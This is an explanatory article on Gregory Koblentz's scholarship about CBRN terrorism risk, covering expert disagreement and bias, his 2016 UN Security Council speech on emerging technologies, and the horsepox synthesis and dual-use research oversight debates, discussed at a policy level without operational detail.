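# Gregory Koblentz on emerging technologies and the future of CBRN terrorism

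## What was the dispute over CBRN terrorism, and how did Koblentz approach it?

CBRN terrorism is the use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by groups or individuals acting outside any government. Academics and officials have argued since the mid-1990s about how likely such attacks are and how many people they could kill. These weapons differ greatly in how hard they are to obtain and how much harm they can do. A nuclear explosive could destroy the centre of a city, but it needs material that governments guard closely. Crude chemical attacks are within reach of far more people but have usually killed few. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, therefore separate CBRN weapons from weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a term they reserve for weapons that do more harm than all but the largest conventional attacks. By their definition, only nuclear weapons always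 qualify, and whether the others do depends on the scale and sophistication of the attack.

Much of the argument concerns the barriers that stop would-be attackers from gaining or using a weapon. Attackers may lack material, money or skill, be unable to run a long secret project, or not want to kill so many people. Part of the skill barrier is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and by working with others. Written instructions do not fully convey it, just as reading surgical textbooks does not make someone able to operate. The more a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, the less an attacker gains from better instructions alone.

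Gregory Koblentz came to this subject through political science. His curriculum vitae lists a master's degree in public policy from Harvard (1999), a doctorate in political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2004), and a 2001 Harvard discussion paper on biological terrorism. He is an associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia and directs its Biodefense Graduate Program, which trains students to work where health, science and security meet. According to his university profile, his main books are *Living Weapons* (2009), on biological warfare and international security, and *Strategic Stability in the Second Nuclear Age* (2014). The university also lists him as editor-in-chief of *The Pandora Report*, a newsletter on global health security, and co-director of an initiative that tracks high-containment laboratories. In 2016 he briefed the United Nations Security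 Council on how emerging technologies affect the threat from non-state actors with weapons of mass destruction.

### The record that all sides argue from

The dispute took shape around the attack of 20 March 1995, when members of Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The national security analyst Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), puts the dead at 13; Ackerman and Jacome give 12 killed and more than 1,000 injured. Aum had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists, but it had tried for years to develop biological weapons and failed. People who worry about CBRN terrorism see Aum as a group that wanted mass death and made some progress towards it, while sceptics see it as the best-equipped terrorist group of its time, which still killed about as many people as a gunman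 might.

In October 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government researcher on biological weapons, had acted alone. Koblentz and Alan Pearson wrote a paper in 2008 on the open questions in that investigation. If the FBI was right, the case offers little evidence of what an outsider could do, because Ivins already had the training and access that most terrorists lack.

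Islamic State is the third case. Hummel and Burpo (2020), in *Small Groups, Big Weapons*, count 76 chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria from 2014 through 2017 but give no death toll. At its height the group had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet Bergen judges its chemical weapons crude and little better than those of its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq. That earlier group used chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, and the CIA officer who ran operations against the bombers told Bergen that the blasts, not the chlorine, killed people.

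Hummel and Burpo, both army officers, wrote their report for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. They also give a total of 525 incidents by non-state actors over 26 years. This total adds up 400 chemical, 107 biological and 18 nuclear entries, which Ackerman and Jacome had drawn from a University of Maryland database, and leaves out 55 radiological ones. The entries record types of agent, and some incidents involved more than one type, so the total counts those incidents more than once. Ackerman and Jacome's own figure is 517 incidents, including radiological cases. Their charts cover the 26 years from 1990 to 2016, but the table used for the total of 525 starts in 1996, and Hummel and Burpo repeat that date in their introduction.

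These small discrepancies matter less than the definition of an "incident", which covers any recorded pursuit or attempted use of a CBRN weapon. The total therefore combines plots that came to nothing with attacks that killed people, and should not be read as 500 attacks. Religious extremists account for 31 percent of the incidents, ethno-nationalists for 22 percent, and lone actors or small cells with idiosyncratic motives for 11 percent. Despite this activity, Ackerman and Jacome find no unequivocal WMD attack by a non-state actor, and Hummel and Burpo describe the incidents as small in scale compared with conventional terrorism. Bergen notes that a man with semi-automatic weapons and no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, roughly ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

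The long list of attempts with few deaths could mean that the barriers hold, or equally that demand for these weapons is persistent and the low death toll reflects a run of luck that will end.

### Optimists, pessimists and pragmatists

Koblentz took up that problem in "Predicting Peril or the Peril of Prediction? Assessing the Risk of CBRN Terrorism", published in *Terrorism and Political Violence* in 2011. He starts by noting that experts draw strikingly different conclusions from the same small body of evidence. He sorts the experts into three schools.

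| School | Broad view of the risk | Koblentz's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Low; the warnings run well ahead of the evidence | Brian Michael Jenkins, Ehud Sprinzak, Milton Leitenberg, John Mueller, Robin Frost |
| Pessimists | High or rising, with mass casualties a real prospect | Richard Falkenrath, Ashton Carter, Richard Danzig, Tara O'Toole, Graham Allison |
| Pragmatists | Real but uneven; it depends on the group and the weapon | Jessica Stern, John Parachini, Jonathan Tucker, Jean Pascal Zanders, Bruce Hoffman, the Gilmore Commission (a US advisory panel) |

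"Optimist" here means only someone who thinks the danger is small. Koblentz cautions that the schools are ideal types that do not exactly match any one scholar's writings or policy preferences, and that the same person may argue from different schools at different times.

The dispute was still sharp. In *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), Leitenberg says that threat scenarios ranged from "very highly exaggerated to hysterical". The scenarios he criticizes include Dark Winter, an exercise that O'Toole helped to design, and the planning scenarios that Danzig proposed for the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. Koblentz lists both O'Toole and Danzig as pessimists. Leitenberg also recalls old predictions of a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, and a later forecast supports his criticism. In 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress judged it more likely than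 not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and by Ackerman and Jacome's standard nobody did. One failed forecast does not settle the matter, since something more likely than not may still not happen, and governments spent heavily on prevention in those years. But pessimists who keep predicting an attack within a decade should explain why it hasn't happened. Bale and Ackerman, in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, trace the split among experts to the aftermath of the Tokyo attack and conclude that neither side proved entirely right.

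### How judgement goes wrong

Koblentz asks why intelligent people who share a set of facts disagree so much, without trying to decide who is right. He looks for the answer in the psychology of judgement. When data are scarce, people rely on mental shortcuts called heuristics, which produce systematic errors, or biases. Psychologists had mostly used this idea to explain why the public misjudges risk. Koblentz applies it to the experts and groups the biases by their effect.

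People can underestimate the risk of CBRN terrorism because an event that has never happened is hard to picture and so seems unlikely. Koblentz gives the example of the anthrax letters, a kind of threat that hardly anyone had studied before October 2001. The two exceptions he names are a 1999 study by the contractor SAIC and a Canadian military experiment early in 2001. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in the foreword to a 1962 book on Pearl Harbor that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

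Other biases push estimates up. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a bare one because vivid detail makes it more convincing. The detailed version can never be more probable, since every added detail is one more thing that has to be true. One of Koblentz's examples is Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event* (1997), a thriller about a biological attack on New York. Bill Clinton read it while president and was alarmed enough to ask officials how plausible the plot was. News coverage has a similar effect, because people judge how common a danger is by how easily they can recall examples. For contrast, Koblentz gives figures for 2007, when AIDS killed 2 million people, avian influenza killed 59, and biological terrorism killed nobody.

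The biases that Koblentz considers most important distort the debate whether they raise or lower estimates of the threat. One is confirmation bias, the habit of accepting evidence that fits one's view and finding fault with the rest. Koblentz observes that experts seldom leave their school, with two notable exceptions: Hoffman, who moved from the optimists to the pragmatists, and Stern, who moved from the pessimists to the pragmatists. This pattern suggests confirmation bias but is somewhat weak evidence of it, because someone who keeps the same opinion for fifteen years may be closed-minded or may have seen nothing that should have changed it.

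Overconfidence belongs in the same group. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on bias and global risks that Koblentz cites repeatedly, imagines asking an expert how strong a radio signal must be to cross some dangerous threshold. The expert guesses 4,000 terawatts, is 99 percent confident that the figure is above 500, and calls 10 terawatts impossible. People who give such ranges are usually far too sure of them, though the method seems sound and the Reactor Safety Study, an early landmark of probabilistic risk assessment, gathered expert opinion in much the same way. A reader who sees only the final number cannot tell how much of it is based on knowledge.

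His recommendations follow from the diagnosis and concern how people assess the risk, rather than how alarmed they should be. He draws on research into "debiasing", or training people out of known errors, and notes stronger evidence that it works for overconfidence than for hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that it was predictable all along. He also looks to the techniques intelligence agencies use to check their analysts' reasoning, and to work on testing whether those techniques help in practice. His other main source is Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, which found that "foxes", who borrow from many ideas, forecast better across regions, topics and periods than "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big idea. A fox in this debate would take arguments from all three schools.

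In the syllabus for his graduate course *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Koblentz 2021), Koblentz assigns his own article and Yudkowsky's chapter in the third week, before the readings on the debate over CBRN terrorism. In the fourth week, students read the pessimist Falkenrath, the optimist Mueller, and the pragmatists Stern, Hoffman and Zanders.

Koblentz's method can make people more careful about their estimates, but it cannot supply the missing data. Showing that a belief has a psychological cause also does not show that it is false. His catalogue includes biases in both directions, so a pessimist can attribute Mueller's calm to a failure of imagination, and Mueller can attribute the pessimist's alarm to thrillers and headlines. The field has not agreed on a better method. *Danger Zone*, a more recent article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, still describes terrorism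 risk assessment as "fragmented in both theory and practice".

### Ten steps

A simple calculation shows why the disagreement is hard to resolve and why the effect of a new technology is hard to predict. The example is illustrative and does not come from Koblentz.

If an attack requires ten independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1 percent. Most people would guess higher because they start from 50 percent and don't adjust down far enough.

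Suppose a new tool makes one of the ten steps certain to succeed. The overall chance of success doubles, to about 0.2 percent. If a more general change instead raises the chance of success at every step from 50 to 80 percent, the overall chance rises to about 11 percent, or roughly 110 times the original figure. On this model, a modest improvement at every step increases the risk far more than removing one barrier entirely.

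Under this model, two reasonable people can also reach very different estimates. Someone who gives each step a 40 percent chance gets an overall chance of about 0.01 percent, while someone who gives each step 60 percent gets 0.6 percent, nearly 60 times as much. No record of past incidents is good enough to distinguish 40 percent from 60 percent.

All these figures rest on assumptions that don't hold for real attackers, and the worst is that success at each step is independent of success at the others. The steps draw on the same people, money and skills, so a group that completes the early ones can probably complete the later ones. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all groups are competent and complete every step, while the other half fail every step. Each step still has a 50 percent success rate across all groups, but the chance of completing all ten is also 50 percent. The true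 figure lies somewhere between 0.1 and 50 percent, and the model cannot determine where. Dependence can also help the defenders, since the secrecy that protects a group may cut it off from people who could teach it the skills it lacks.

Attackers can also try again. Three attempts at a 50 percent step give an 87.5 percent chance of passing it, and if all ten steps allow three attempts, the overall chance rises from 0.1 to about 26 percent. But each attempt takes time and money and gives the police another chance to notice. More attackers also make a success more likely. If a thousand separate groups each had a 0.1 percent chance, the odds that at least one would succeed would be better than even. The 517 recorded incidents represent far fewer than a thousand serious programmes, but a tiny chance per plot doesn't by itself mean the overall risk is small.

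Terrorists' ability to change their plans also makes the risk hard to estimate. A fixed list of steps assumes that the attacker follows one path whatever the defenders do, but a real group can switch to another weapon or go back to guns and bombs. Koblentz cites a 2010 exchange among risk analysts over how to model such an intelligent adversary. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that published estimates for nuclear terrorism differ wildly, even though the necessary steps are better understood than for most other weapons.

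## What does the 2020 article say that new technologies change?

Koblentz's *Emerging Technologies and the Future of CBRN Terrorism* is a 20-page article published on 16 June 2020 in *The Washington Quarterly*, an international affairs journal. In his curriculum vitae, Koblentz lists it among his non-peer-reviewed articles and opinion pieces, under the shorter title "Emerging Technologies and CBRN Terrorism". The article's full text could not be consulted, so what follows does not summarize its thesis, conclusions or recommendations.

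Koblentz addressed the same question four years earlier, when he briefed the UN Security Council on 23 August 2016. The verbatim record of the Council's *7758th meeting* (2016) contains the whole speech. It was short, and Koblentz referred the diplomats to a longer paper for the details. He may also have changed his mind by 2020. But the speech shows which technologies worried him and why, and it can be compared with assessments that other specialists published between 2018 and 2020.

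### Five technologies

The Council was reviewing Resolution 1540, its 2004 requirement that every state keep CBRN weapons away from non-state actors. Koblentz called the resolution one of the most important tools for that purpose, and argued that science had advanced a long way since its adoption. He wanted governments to predict how people might misuse new technologies and to act before a disaster. He discussed five developments.

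Koblentz described what each technology might let someone do but did not sort the technologies by barrier, so the middle column of this table is an interpretation of his remarks.

| Technology | Barrier it could lower | Weapons or targets Koblentz mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Delivery; security around guarded sites | Chemical and biological weapons; attacks on nuclear and chemical facilities |
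| 3D printing | Skill; access to controlled equipment | CBRN weapons in general, with one chemical example |
| The Dark Web (a hidden part of the internet) | Material; secrecy; payment | Mainly chemical and biological |
| Malicious software | Security around guarded sites | Nuclear, biological and chemical facilities |
| Gene editing | Skill; cost | Biological |

His evidence was strongest for drones, because Hamas, Hizbullah and Islamic State were already flying them. He also cited unidentified drones over reactors in France and Belgium in 2014, and another over a US Navy base that hosts missile submarines. These flights are weaker evidence, since nobody knew who was flying the drones or why. None of his examples involved a chemical or biological agent, and he thought commercial drones probably couldn't carry a nuclear weapon.

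Koblentz's main point about 3D printing was that automation takes much of the skill out of making things. Amateurs had printed plastic handguns, and scientists had printed small devices for making chemicals. He also quoted a forecast that the market would reach $30 billion by 2022, which is some indication of how common the printers would become, but not of how useful they would be to a terrorist. A terrorist with a printer could do without a machinist, but would still need someone who knows what to make, as well as the nuclear material or the pathogen.

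The Dark Web was the only one of the five technologies for which Koblentz could cite an actual illegal trade in toxins. In 2014 the United States arrested two people who had sold ricin and abrin to customers in North America, Europe and Asia. The promised anonymity therefore failed at least twice, though we can't tell from the arrests how many other sales went unnoticed.

Koblentz's evidence on malicious software was a finding by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organization, that 20 countries with weapon-usable nuclear material or nuclear power plants did not meet even the most basic requirements of cybersecurity. This is worrying, but it doesn't show whether any terrorist group could exploit the gaps. Sabotage by malicious software also differs from the other dangers on his list because the attacker would not need to build or buy a weapon. The reactor or chemical plant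 would supply the hazardous material. An attacker who flew an explosive drone at such a site would also not need to obtain the material.

Koblentz relied on a warning from the US Director of National Intelligence that misuse of gene editing, deliberate or not, could have grave economic or security consequences. Scientists had developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR only about three years earlier, and it let them alter the genomes of practically any organism more precisely, cheaply and reliably than before. This was the most speculative of the five cases. Koblentz based it on what scientists could do with CRISPR and gave no example of a terrorist who had tried to use it.

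### How a "may" became a "likely"

Koblentz hedged most of these claims. He said that people who cannot buy controlled items "may be able to print them themselves one day". *States Must Urgently Refocus on Eliminating Nuclear Arms*, the United Nations' press summary from the same day, reports him as saying that they "could likely make it with a 3-D printer", which makes the possibility sound likelier and more immediate. The next speaker at the meeting, the UN disarmament chief Kim Won-soo, said Koblentz had indicated that new technology would multiply the repercussions of an attack, though Koblentz had mostly discussed what might become possible.

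Koblentz told the Council that the world should not be "one click away from a cyber-Chernobyl", the kind of vivid image that his 2011 article had warned could inflate estimates of risk. That was the line the United Nations press office quoted from his speech in its opening summary of the meeting.

### Seven shared traits

More generally, the Security Council speech listed seven characteristics that the five technologies share, all beginning with the letter D. The technologies are dual-use, disruptive, subject to rapid diffusion, partly digital, decentralized, prone to "deskilling", and popular with do-it-yourself enthusiasts.

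These technologies are dual-use and disruptive, so governments can't simply ban them. They have peaceful as well as harmful applications and can transform whole industries, so companies, charities and governments all want them. Diffusion and decentralization make supply harder to control. New products spread quickly through international trade, and innovation and industry are no longer based mainly in the West, so a few Western governments cannot restrict access by agreeing among themselves.

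The digital component also weakens export controls designed for physical goods. Customs officers can inspect a machine part at a border, but the file that tells a 3D printer how to make the part is small enough for anyone to email.

By "deskilling", Koblentz meant that people now need less expertise to use these technologies. This change matters most for the dispute over CBRN terrorism, because sceptics put so much weight on skill. If it is true of every task in a weapons project, one of the main reasons for the low death toll is disappearing. But a project can remain difficult even if some of its tools become easier to use. Koblentz's examples show deskilling in particular tasks, such as fabrication and gene editing. They do not show how much expertise an attacker would still need for the rest, and he did not try to estimate it in the speech.

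Another speaker that day, Emmanuel Roux of the international police organization INTERPOL, unintentionally illustrated the difficulty. He described a chemistry and physics student's laptop, seized in Syria in 2014, that held a 19-page document on developing biological weapons. Roux offered this as a concrete sign that Islamic State was gaining access to advanced expertise. The document is good evidence of interest but much weaker evidence of ability, since documents leave out tacit knowledge.

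The do-it-yourself movement could do more to spread tacit knowledge than better instructions. Koblentz pointed to lively international communities of amateurs working on drones, 3D printing and synthetic biology. Their members learn from one another, which is how tacit knowledge usually spreads. They also notice one another's behaviour, so a member with violent plans would risk exposure. Koblentz mentioned the communities only as something that makes misuse harder to prevent.

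### The barriers he left out, and what he recommended

Koblentz said almost nothing about the barriers that new technologies would leave in place, apart from remarking that commercial drones probably could not carry nuclear weapons. None of his five technologies would give a terrorist a new way to produce the material for a nuclear explosive. He did not discuss whether more groups wanted to kill on a large scale, or whether a small group could stay together through a long secret project. The speech would therefore be lopsided as a complete risk assessment, but the Council had asked about advances in technology, and he had only a few minutes.

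In 2014 Koblentz gave a talk on tacit knowledge in Chinese-Soviet nuclear cooperation and published a book review titled "Beyond Technology: The Social Dimensions of Biological Weapon Threats", so the omission doesn't mean that he thought only hardware mattered.

Koblentz's recommendations in 2016 were modest. He asked the Security Council to update Resolution 1540 to reflect scientific change, and he listed ways the same technologies could help defenders. Drones and ground robots could detect CBRN weapons, watch borders and dispose of bombs. Biometric checks and radio tags could protect stores of dangerous material. Data analysis could improve export controls, and better sensors could detect the production or transport of weapons. He did not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more overall.

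Some states took up the theme. Malaysia, which chaired the meeting, called on the committee that oversees the resolution to review scientific advances regularly. According to the United Nations summary, Spain's representative was concerned that export-control arrangements such as the Missile Technology Control Regime did not cover drones used to deliver these weapons. Angola's representative, however, said that in Africa the real weapons of mass destruction were small arms.

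### How much had the barriers fallen by 2020?

Two months before Koblentz's article appeared, Hummel and Burpo gave a bolder account in their report for West Point. They argue that the sale of new technologies on the open market is reducing the financial, intellectual and material barriers to WMD. They consider synthetic biology, 3D printing and drones, each in relation to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They focus on commerce because customers who buy a finished product or service benefit from the company's investment and expertise without having to reproduce either. A state weapons programme once had to pay for its own laboratories and train its own specialists.

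The historical half of Hummel and Burpo's argument is less secure. They assume that only states used to be able to develop WMD and that this is now changing. As evidence of terrorists' long interest in such weapons, they cite their count of 525 incidents, large and small. If WMD means any chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, then Aum Shinrikyo had broken the state monopoly by 1995, so recent technology can't have ended it. If WMD means only weapons that cause destruction on a huge scale, the assumption is sounder, but most of the 525 incidents are then barely relevant to it.

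Kallenborn (2019) was more restrained in *Bombs, Drones, and Iridium*, a presentation to a nuclear security workshop. He judged that emerging technologies were "moderately reducing" the barriers to acquiring and delivering CBRN weapons and also offered new means of causing mass casualties. For nuclear and radiological terrorism, he told his audience to worry most about drones.

The most useful part of Kallenborn's assessment is his attention to the attackers as well as their tools. He thought terrorists still had the motivation, citing Islamic State's chemical attacks, a ricin plot in Germany and ideologies that favour mass harm. But he rated their capabilities as low because their organizations had degraded, more attackers were acting alone, and they were concentrating on unsophisticated attacks. If a technology becomes easier to use while the people who might misuse it become less competent,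 the overall risk depends on which change is larger.

The ten-step example from the previous section illustrates how barriers can fall without the overall risk rising. If new tools improve the odds at every step by a tenth, from 50 to 55 percent, the overall chance of success rises to about 0.25 percent, or 2.6 times the original. But if weaker organization had first cut the odds at each step from 50 to 45 percent, the same tools would raise them only to 49.5 percent, leaving the overall chance slightly below the original. These numbers are invented, and the earlier caveats about independence still apply.

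Bleek (2020) made a similar distinction in *Drones and CBRN Terrorism Threats and Responses*, a presentation given twelve days before Koblentz's article was published. He called scenarios of a drone apocalypse overblown, with or without CBRN weapons, but expected drones to give terrorists new capabilities, some of them related to CBRN weapons. Like Koblentz in 2016, he noted that drones would also help the authorities defend against attacks and deal with the aftermath.

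Ackerman and Jacome had taken a middle position in their article (NDU Press, 2018). They thought a true WMD was probably out of terrorists' reach in all but a few scenarios, but that technology could bring about a dramatic shift. They disagree with Hummel and Burpo partly about timing, treating as possible a shift that Hummel and Burpo describe as under way. All of these experts thought the new technologies were relevant.

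It is hard to say who was closest to the truth, because words such as "reducing" and "moderately" come without a baseline or a unit. Newer work has the same problem. Harmouch (2026), writing about al-Qaeda in *The Washington Quarterly*, also says that the technical barriers that once confined WMD to states have eroded. Among other measures, she recommends early-warning indicators for non-state CBRN activity. These would also help settle the older dispute if researchers recorded the same indicators every year. At present, readers can't check how far the barriers fell between the claims made in 2016, 2020 and 2026.

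## How does Koblentz's other work treat synthetic biology, the pandemic and AI?

Koblentz's speech to the Security Council dealt with technologies, but much of his other writing concerns the people who would have to make a biological weapon work and the people who judge from a distance whether they could.

In 2014 Koblentz reviewed *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Kathleen Vogel's book on how intelligence analysts assess biological weapons. Vogel argues that social factors in laboratories, government agencies and politics have shaped American assessments since the 1990s. Her cases cover both states and non-state actors, and include Soviet work on anthrax weapons, Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories and two experiments with synthetic genomes. Koblentz ranked the book among the most important recent works on biological weapons, and credited Vogel with challenging assumptions that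 most biodefence specialists had never examined. The publisher chose those lines to promote the book, so they leave out any criticism he made. His 2011 article had traced bad estimates to the psychology of individual experts, and in the review he accepted that organizations can distort estimates too.

### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

Seth Baum proposed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that non-contagious biological weapons could replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent, because they could threaten large populations without risking a nuclear winter. Koblentz (2015) replied in *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* that these weapons would make a poor deterrent. He had already made the basic point in *Living Weapons* (2009).

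He gave three reasons. The effects of a nuclear explosion are immediate and predictable, while those of a biological attack are slow and depend on the environment and on how the disease behaves in its victims. Defenders can limit the harm from a biological attack with masks, vaccines and early treatment, but nothing comparable works against a nuclear explosion. Finally, a state that depends on surprise has to hide its weapons, so it cannot display them to frighten an enemy. If an insider defects, as the Soviet biologist Vladimir Pasechnik did, the enemy can start to prepare.

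This argument concerns only states, so it offers limited reassurance about terrorists. A deterrent has to work reliably and enemies have to believe in it, but a terrorist group may be content with an attack that might work. Secrecy, which weakens a deterrent, suits terrorists. Only the point about defences applies easily to them, because vaccines and early detection would limit an attack by anyone. Koblentz named smallpox as one of the diseases for which defenders already had vaccines or treatments, but he was less confident two years later.

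### The horsepox experiment

Koblentz (2018) writes in *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight*, a commentary for the Pandora Report, that smallpox killed about 300 million people before a global vaccination campaign eradicated it. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today are susceptible. As far as anyone knows, the virus survives only in two laboratories designated by the World Health Organization (WHO). Koblentz's interest in the subject was longstanding, with a 2003 talk on the proliferation of smallpox and a 2007 talk on the availability of the virus listed in Koblentz's curriculum vitae.

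In March 2017 the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals announced that Canadian scientists had built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. Tonix had paid for the work and hoped to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox does not infect people, but the methods used to recreate it might help someone recreate the smallpox virus. David Evans, who led the research at the University of Alberta, told the WHO about this risk.

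Koblentz (2017), in *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus*, wrote that two barriers had kept smallpox from returning for 40 years: the extreme difficulty of obtaining the virus, and the existence of effective vaccines and treatments. He thought the new techniques could remove both. ContagionLive's *Synthesizing Biological Threats* made the much stronger claim that the experiment had removed them.

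Koblentz worried mainly about legitimate laboratories, and less about a terrorist who might read about the experiment and copy it. He expected such laboratories around the world to start making viruses of this family routinely, for research and medicine. Their scientists would also gain the expertise to make smallpox, and few rules would govern them. He named four kinds of actor who might exploit this: a disgruntled or radicalized scientist, a sophisticated terrorist group, an unscrupulous company and a rogue state. A laboratory accident could also bring smallpox back.

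This account of risk is more social than the one he gave the Security Council in 2016, when he stressed that new tools reduce the need for expertise. In the horsepox case, expertise itself spreads through ordinary jobs and training until more people have it than governments can track. The first actor on his list resembles Bruce Ivins, the insider whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

*PLOS One* published the horsepox research on 19 January 2018. The journal's dual-use committee had unanimously supported publication, reasoning that the scientists used methods already familiar from work on other viruses and that the benefits, especially for vaccines, outweighed the risks. Koblentz responded the next day in the Pandora Report, arguing that the scientists had overcome problems that earlier work had not, that the committee had offered no evidence for the benefits, and that the research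 was "all risk and no reward". He also called the published methods a blueprint for recreating smallpox.

The word "blueprint" does not fit well with his argument of the previous year. The journal was the right place to stop the danger if written instructions are enough. Both instructions and practice may matter, but if practice matters more, refusing to publish would have achieved little, and governments should concentrate on laboratories and on the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

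Other specialists disagreed about how far the barrier had fallen. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such experiments would remain technically challenging after publication, which limits misuse by some types of actor. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, was closer to Koblentz's view. He thought publication had lowered the technical hurdles and that the benefits did not justify it, and he wanted stronger oversight of experiments that increase the risk of a pandemic.

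Koblentz and DiEuliis's group disagree less than they appear to. A task can be too hard for amateurs but possible for trained scientists with a good laboratory, and Koblentz was mostly worried about such scientists. It is harder to predict how many of them there will be in ten or twenty years, and nobody could settle that by examining a single experiment.

### Was the vaccine worth the risk?

In March 2018 the journal *mSphere* published a commentary by Koblentz alongside one by DiEuliis and Gronvall. Imperiale (2018), in *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*, introduced the debate as weighing the benefit of a new vaccine against the risk of someone releasing smallpox on a largely unvaccinated population. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, concentrated on the benefit. He found that Tonix relied on four assumptions, and he doubted all of them.

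| What Tonix assumed | Koblentz's objection |
|---|---|
| The modern smallpox vaccine descends from horsepox | The recreated strain came from a horse in Mongolia in 1976 and is more likely a cousin of the vaccine virus than its ancestor |
| Horsepox would make a safer vaccine | Nothing in the virus's genome gave good reason to expect fewer side effects |
| Existing vaccines are not safe enough | Older vaccines caused heart inflammation in a few people, but the newer ones that the United States, Japan and Canada stockpile do not |
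| Somebody will buy a new vaccine | The United States, the only large enough market, wanted to improve the vaccines it had |

Koblentz also raised concrete commercial objections. Tonix had pointed to the sale of a vaccine maker, Acambis, for $513 million in 2008. Koblentz noted that the price covered the whole company, including other vaccines in development and a smallpox vaccine that already had a licence and a long government contract. In 2017 another buyer paid $125 million for the same smallpox vaccine, two factories and a government contract. Tonix had none of these assets, only an experimental product. One expert estimated that a new smallpox vaccine and a plant to make it would cost at least $750 million.

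Koblentz wrote that all four assumptions had to be true for the full benefit to appear. If each had, for example, an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41 percent. But the first assumption matters less than the rest, because a vaccine can be safe whatever its ancestry, and only trials can show whether it is.

Misuse also requires a series of conditions to be met, as in the earlier ten-step example. Koblentz acknowledged that the risks of dual-use research are largely theoretical and come from unknown future adversaries. He called weighing them against uncertain benefits a "wicked problem". A weak case for the vaccine makes the experiment harder to justify but doesn't make an attack more likely.

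He had also softened his view. In January he saw risks but no benefits in the research. By March he acknowledged that it might help scientists study viral genomes or develop viruses that attack cancer, and he focused his criticism on the vaccine.

Koblentz's case against Tonix relied partly on how good the existing vaccines were, which is somewhat at odds with his warning in the 2017 article that the new techniques could remove the protection vaccines gave. Part of the explanation may be that this protection was already uneven. The United States aimed to hold enough second-generation vaccine for 300 million people and newer vaccine for another 66 million. Most other countries with stockpiles held mainly the oldest kind, and many of those stockpiles were small.

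### The gap in oversight

Koblentz's firmest conclusion was that nobody had a legal duty to review the experiment's risks before the work began. American rules on dual-use research covered only institutions that received federal money for the life sciences. Tonix received none, and Canadian rules did not cover the experiment either.

He expected this gap to grow. Koblentz wrote that in 2013 the federal government paid for less than half of American scientific research for the first time, although the news report he cites concerns only basic research. Companies, foundations and individuals were paying for more. He also pointed to crowdfunding, such as a project to make glowing plants that raised $484,000 in under two months.

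Federal agencies ask other scientists to review a proposal before funding it, but Koblentz worried that private funders might not. He also worried that exempting privately funded research from the government's rules gave scientists who want to do the riskiest work an incentive to seek private money. He therefore wanted the government to extend its rules to this research, which he called "just one small step". According to ContagionLive, his 2017 recommendations had also included action by the WHO, and annual training and codes of conduct for companies that make DNA.

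This argument is stronger than his forecast about smallpox because it does not depend on knowing how likely an attack is. Even someone who thinks the danger is tiny can ask why a risky experiment should need a review when a government funds it but not when a company does.

In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesized a second virus of the same family, vaccinia, the basis of most smallpox vaccines. In *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, Koblentz pointed out that hardly anyone noticed, although the first experiment had alarmed experts and newspapers. In 2017 he had predicted that making such viruses would become routine, and had named vaccinia as an example. The lack of reaction is some evidence that people were getting used to such experiments. But the same company was behind both projects, so the announcement does not show that the capability had spread around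 the world.

### Gene editing and tools for defenders

Koblentz was also working on CRISPR while he was writing about horsepox. His curriculum vitae lists a grant from the Smith Richardson Foundation for 2017 and 2018 to assess the risks and benefits of genome editing and the options for governing it. He published *Editing Biosecurity* in 2018 with Jesse Kirkpatrick, Megan Palmer and three others. Two working papers from the same project covered how to assess biotechnology's risks and how to govern it. In 2021 he published an article with Kirkpatrick, Palmer and Kyle Watters on what CRISPR might mean for global health security.

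The project was broader than his 2016 remarks on gene editing, covering benefits and regulation as well as misuse. Its titles don't mention terrorists or show whether the team thought CRISPR would help them much. In 2021, Koblentz co-wrote two more articles, which examined the dual-use risks of vaccine technologies and of the rapid growth in pandemic research. As with horsepox, the risks they examined came from research that scientists do for good reasons.

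He also worked on technology that helps the authorities. Cheminformatics is the use of computers to store, search and compare information about chemicals. In 2020 Koblentz, the chemist Stefano Costanzi and Richard Cupitt published an article on using it to strengthen controls on chemical weapons and their ingredients. In a second article that year, they and two further co-authors added chemical structures to the lists of substances that international agreements control. A structure identifies a chemical more reliably than a name, because one chemical can have several names and an official may not recognize all of them.

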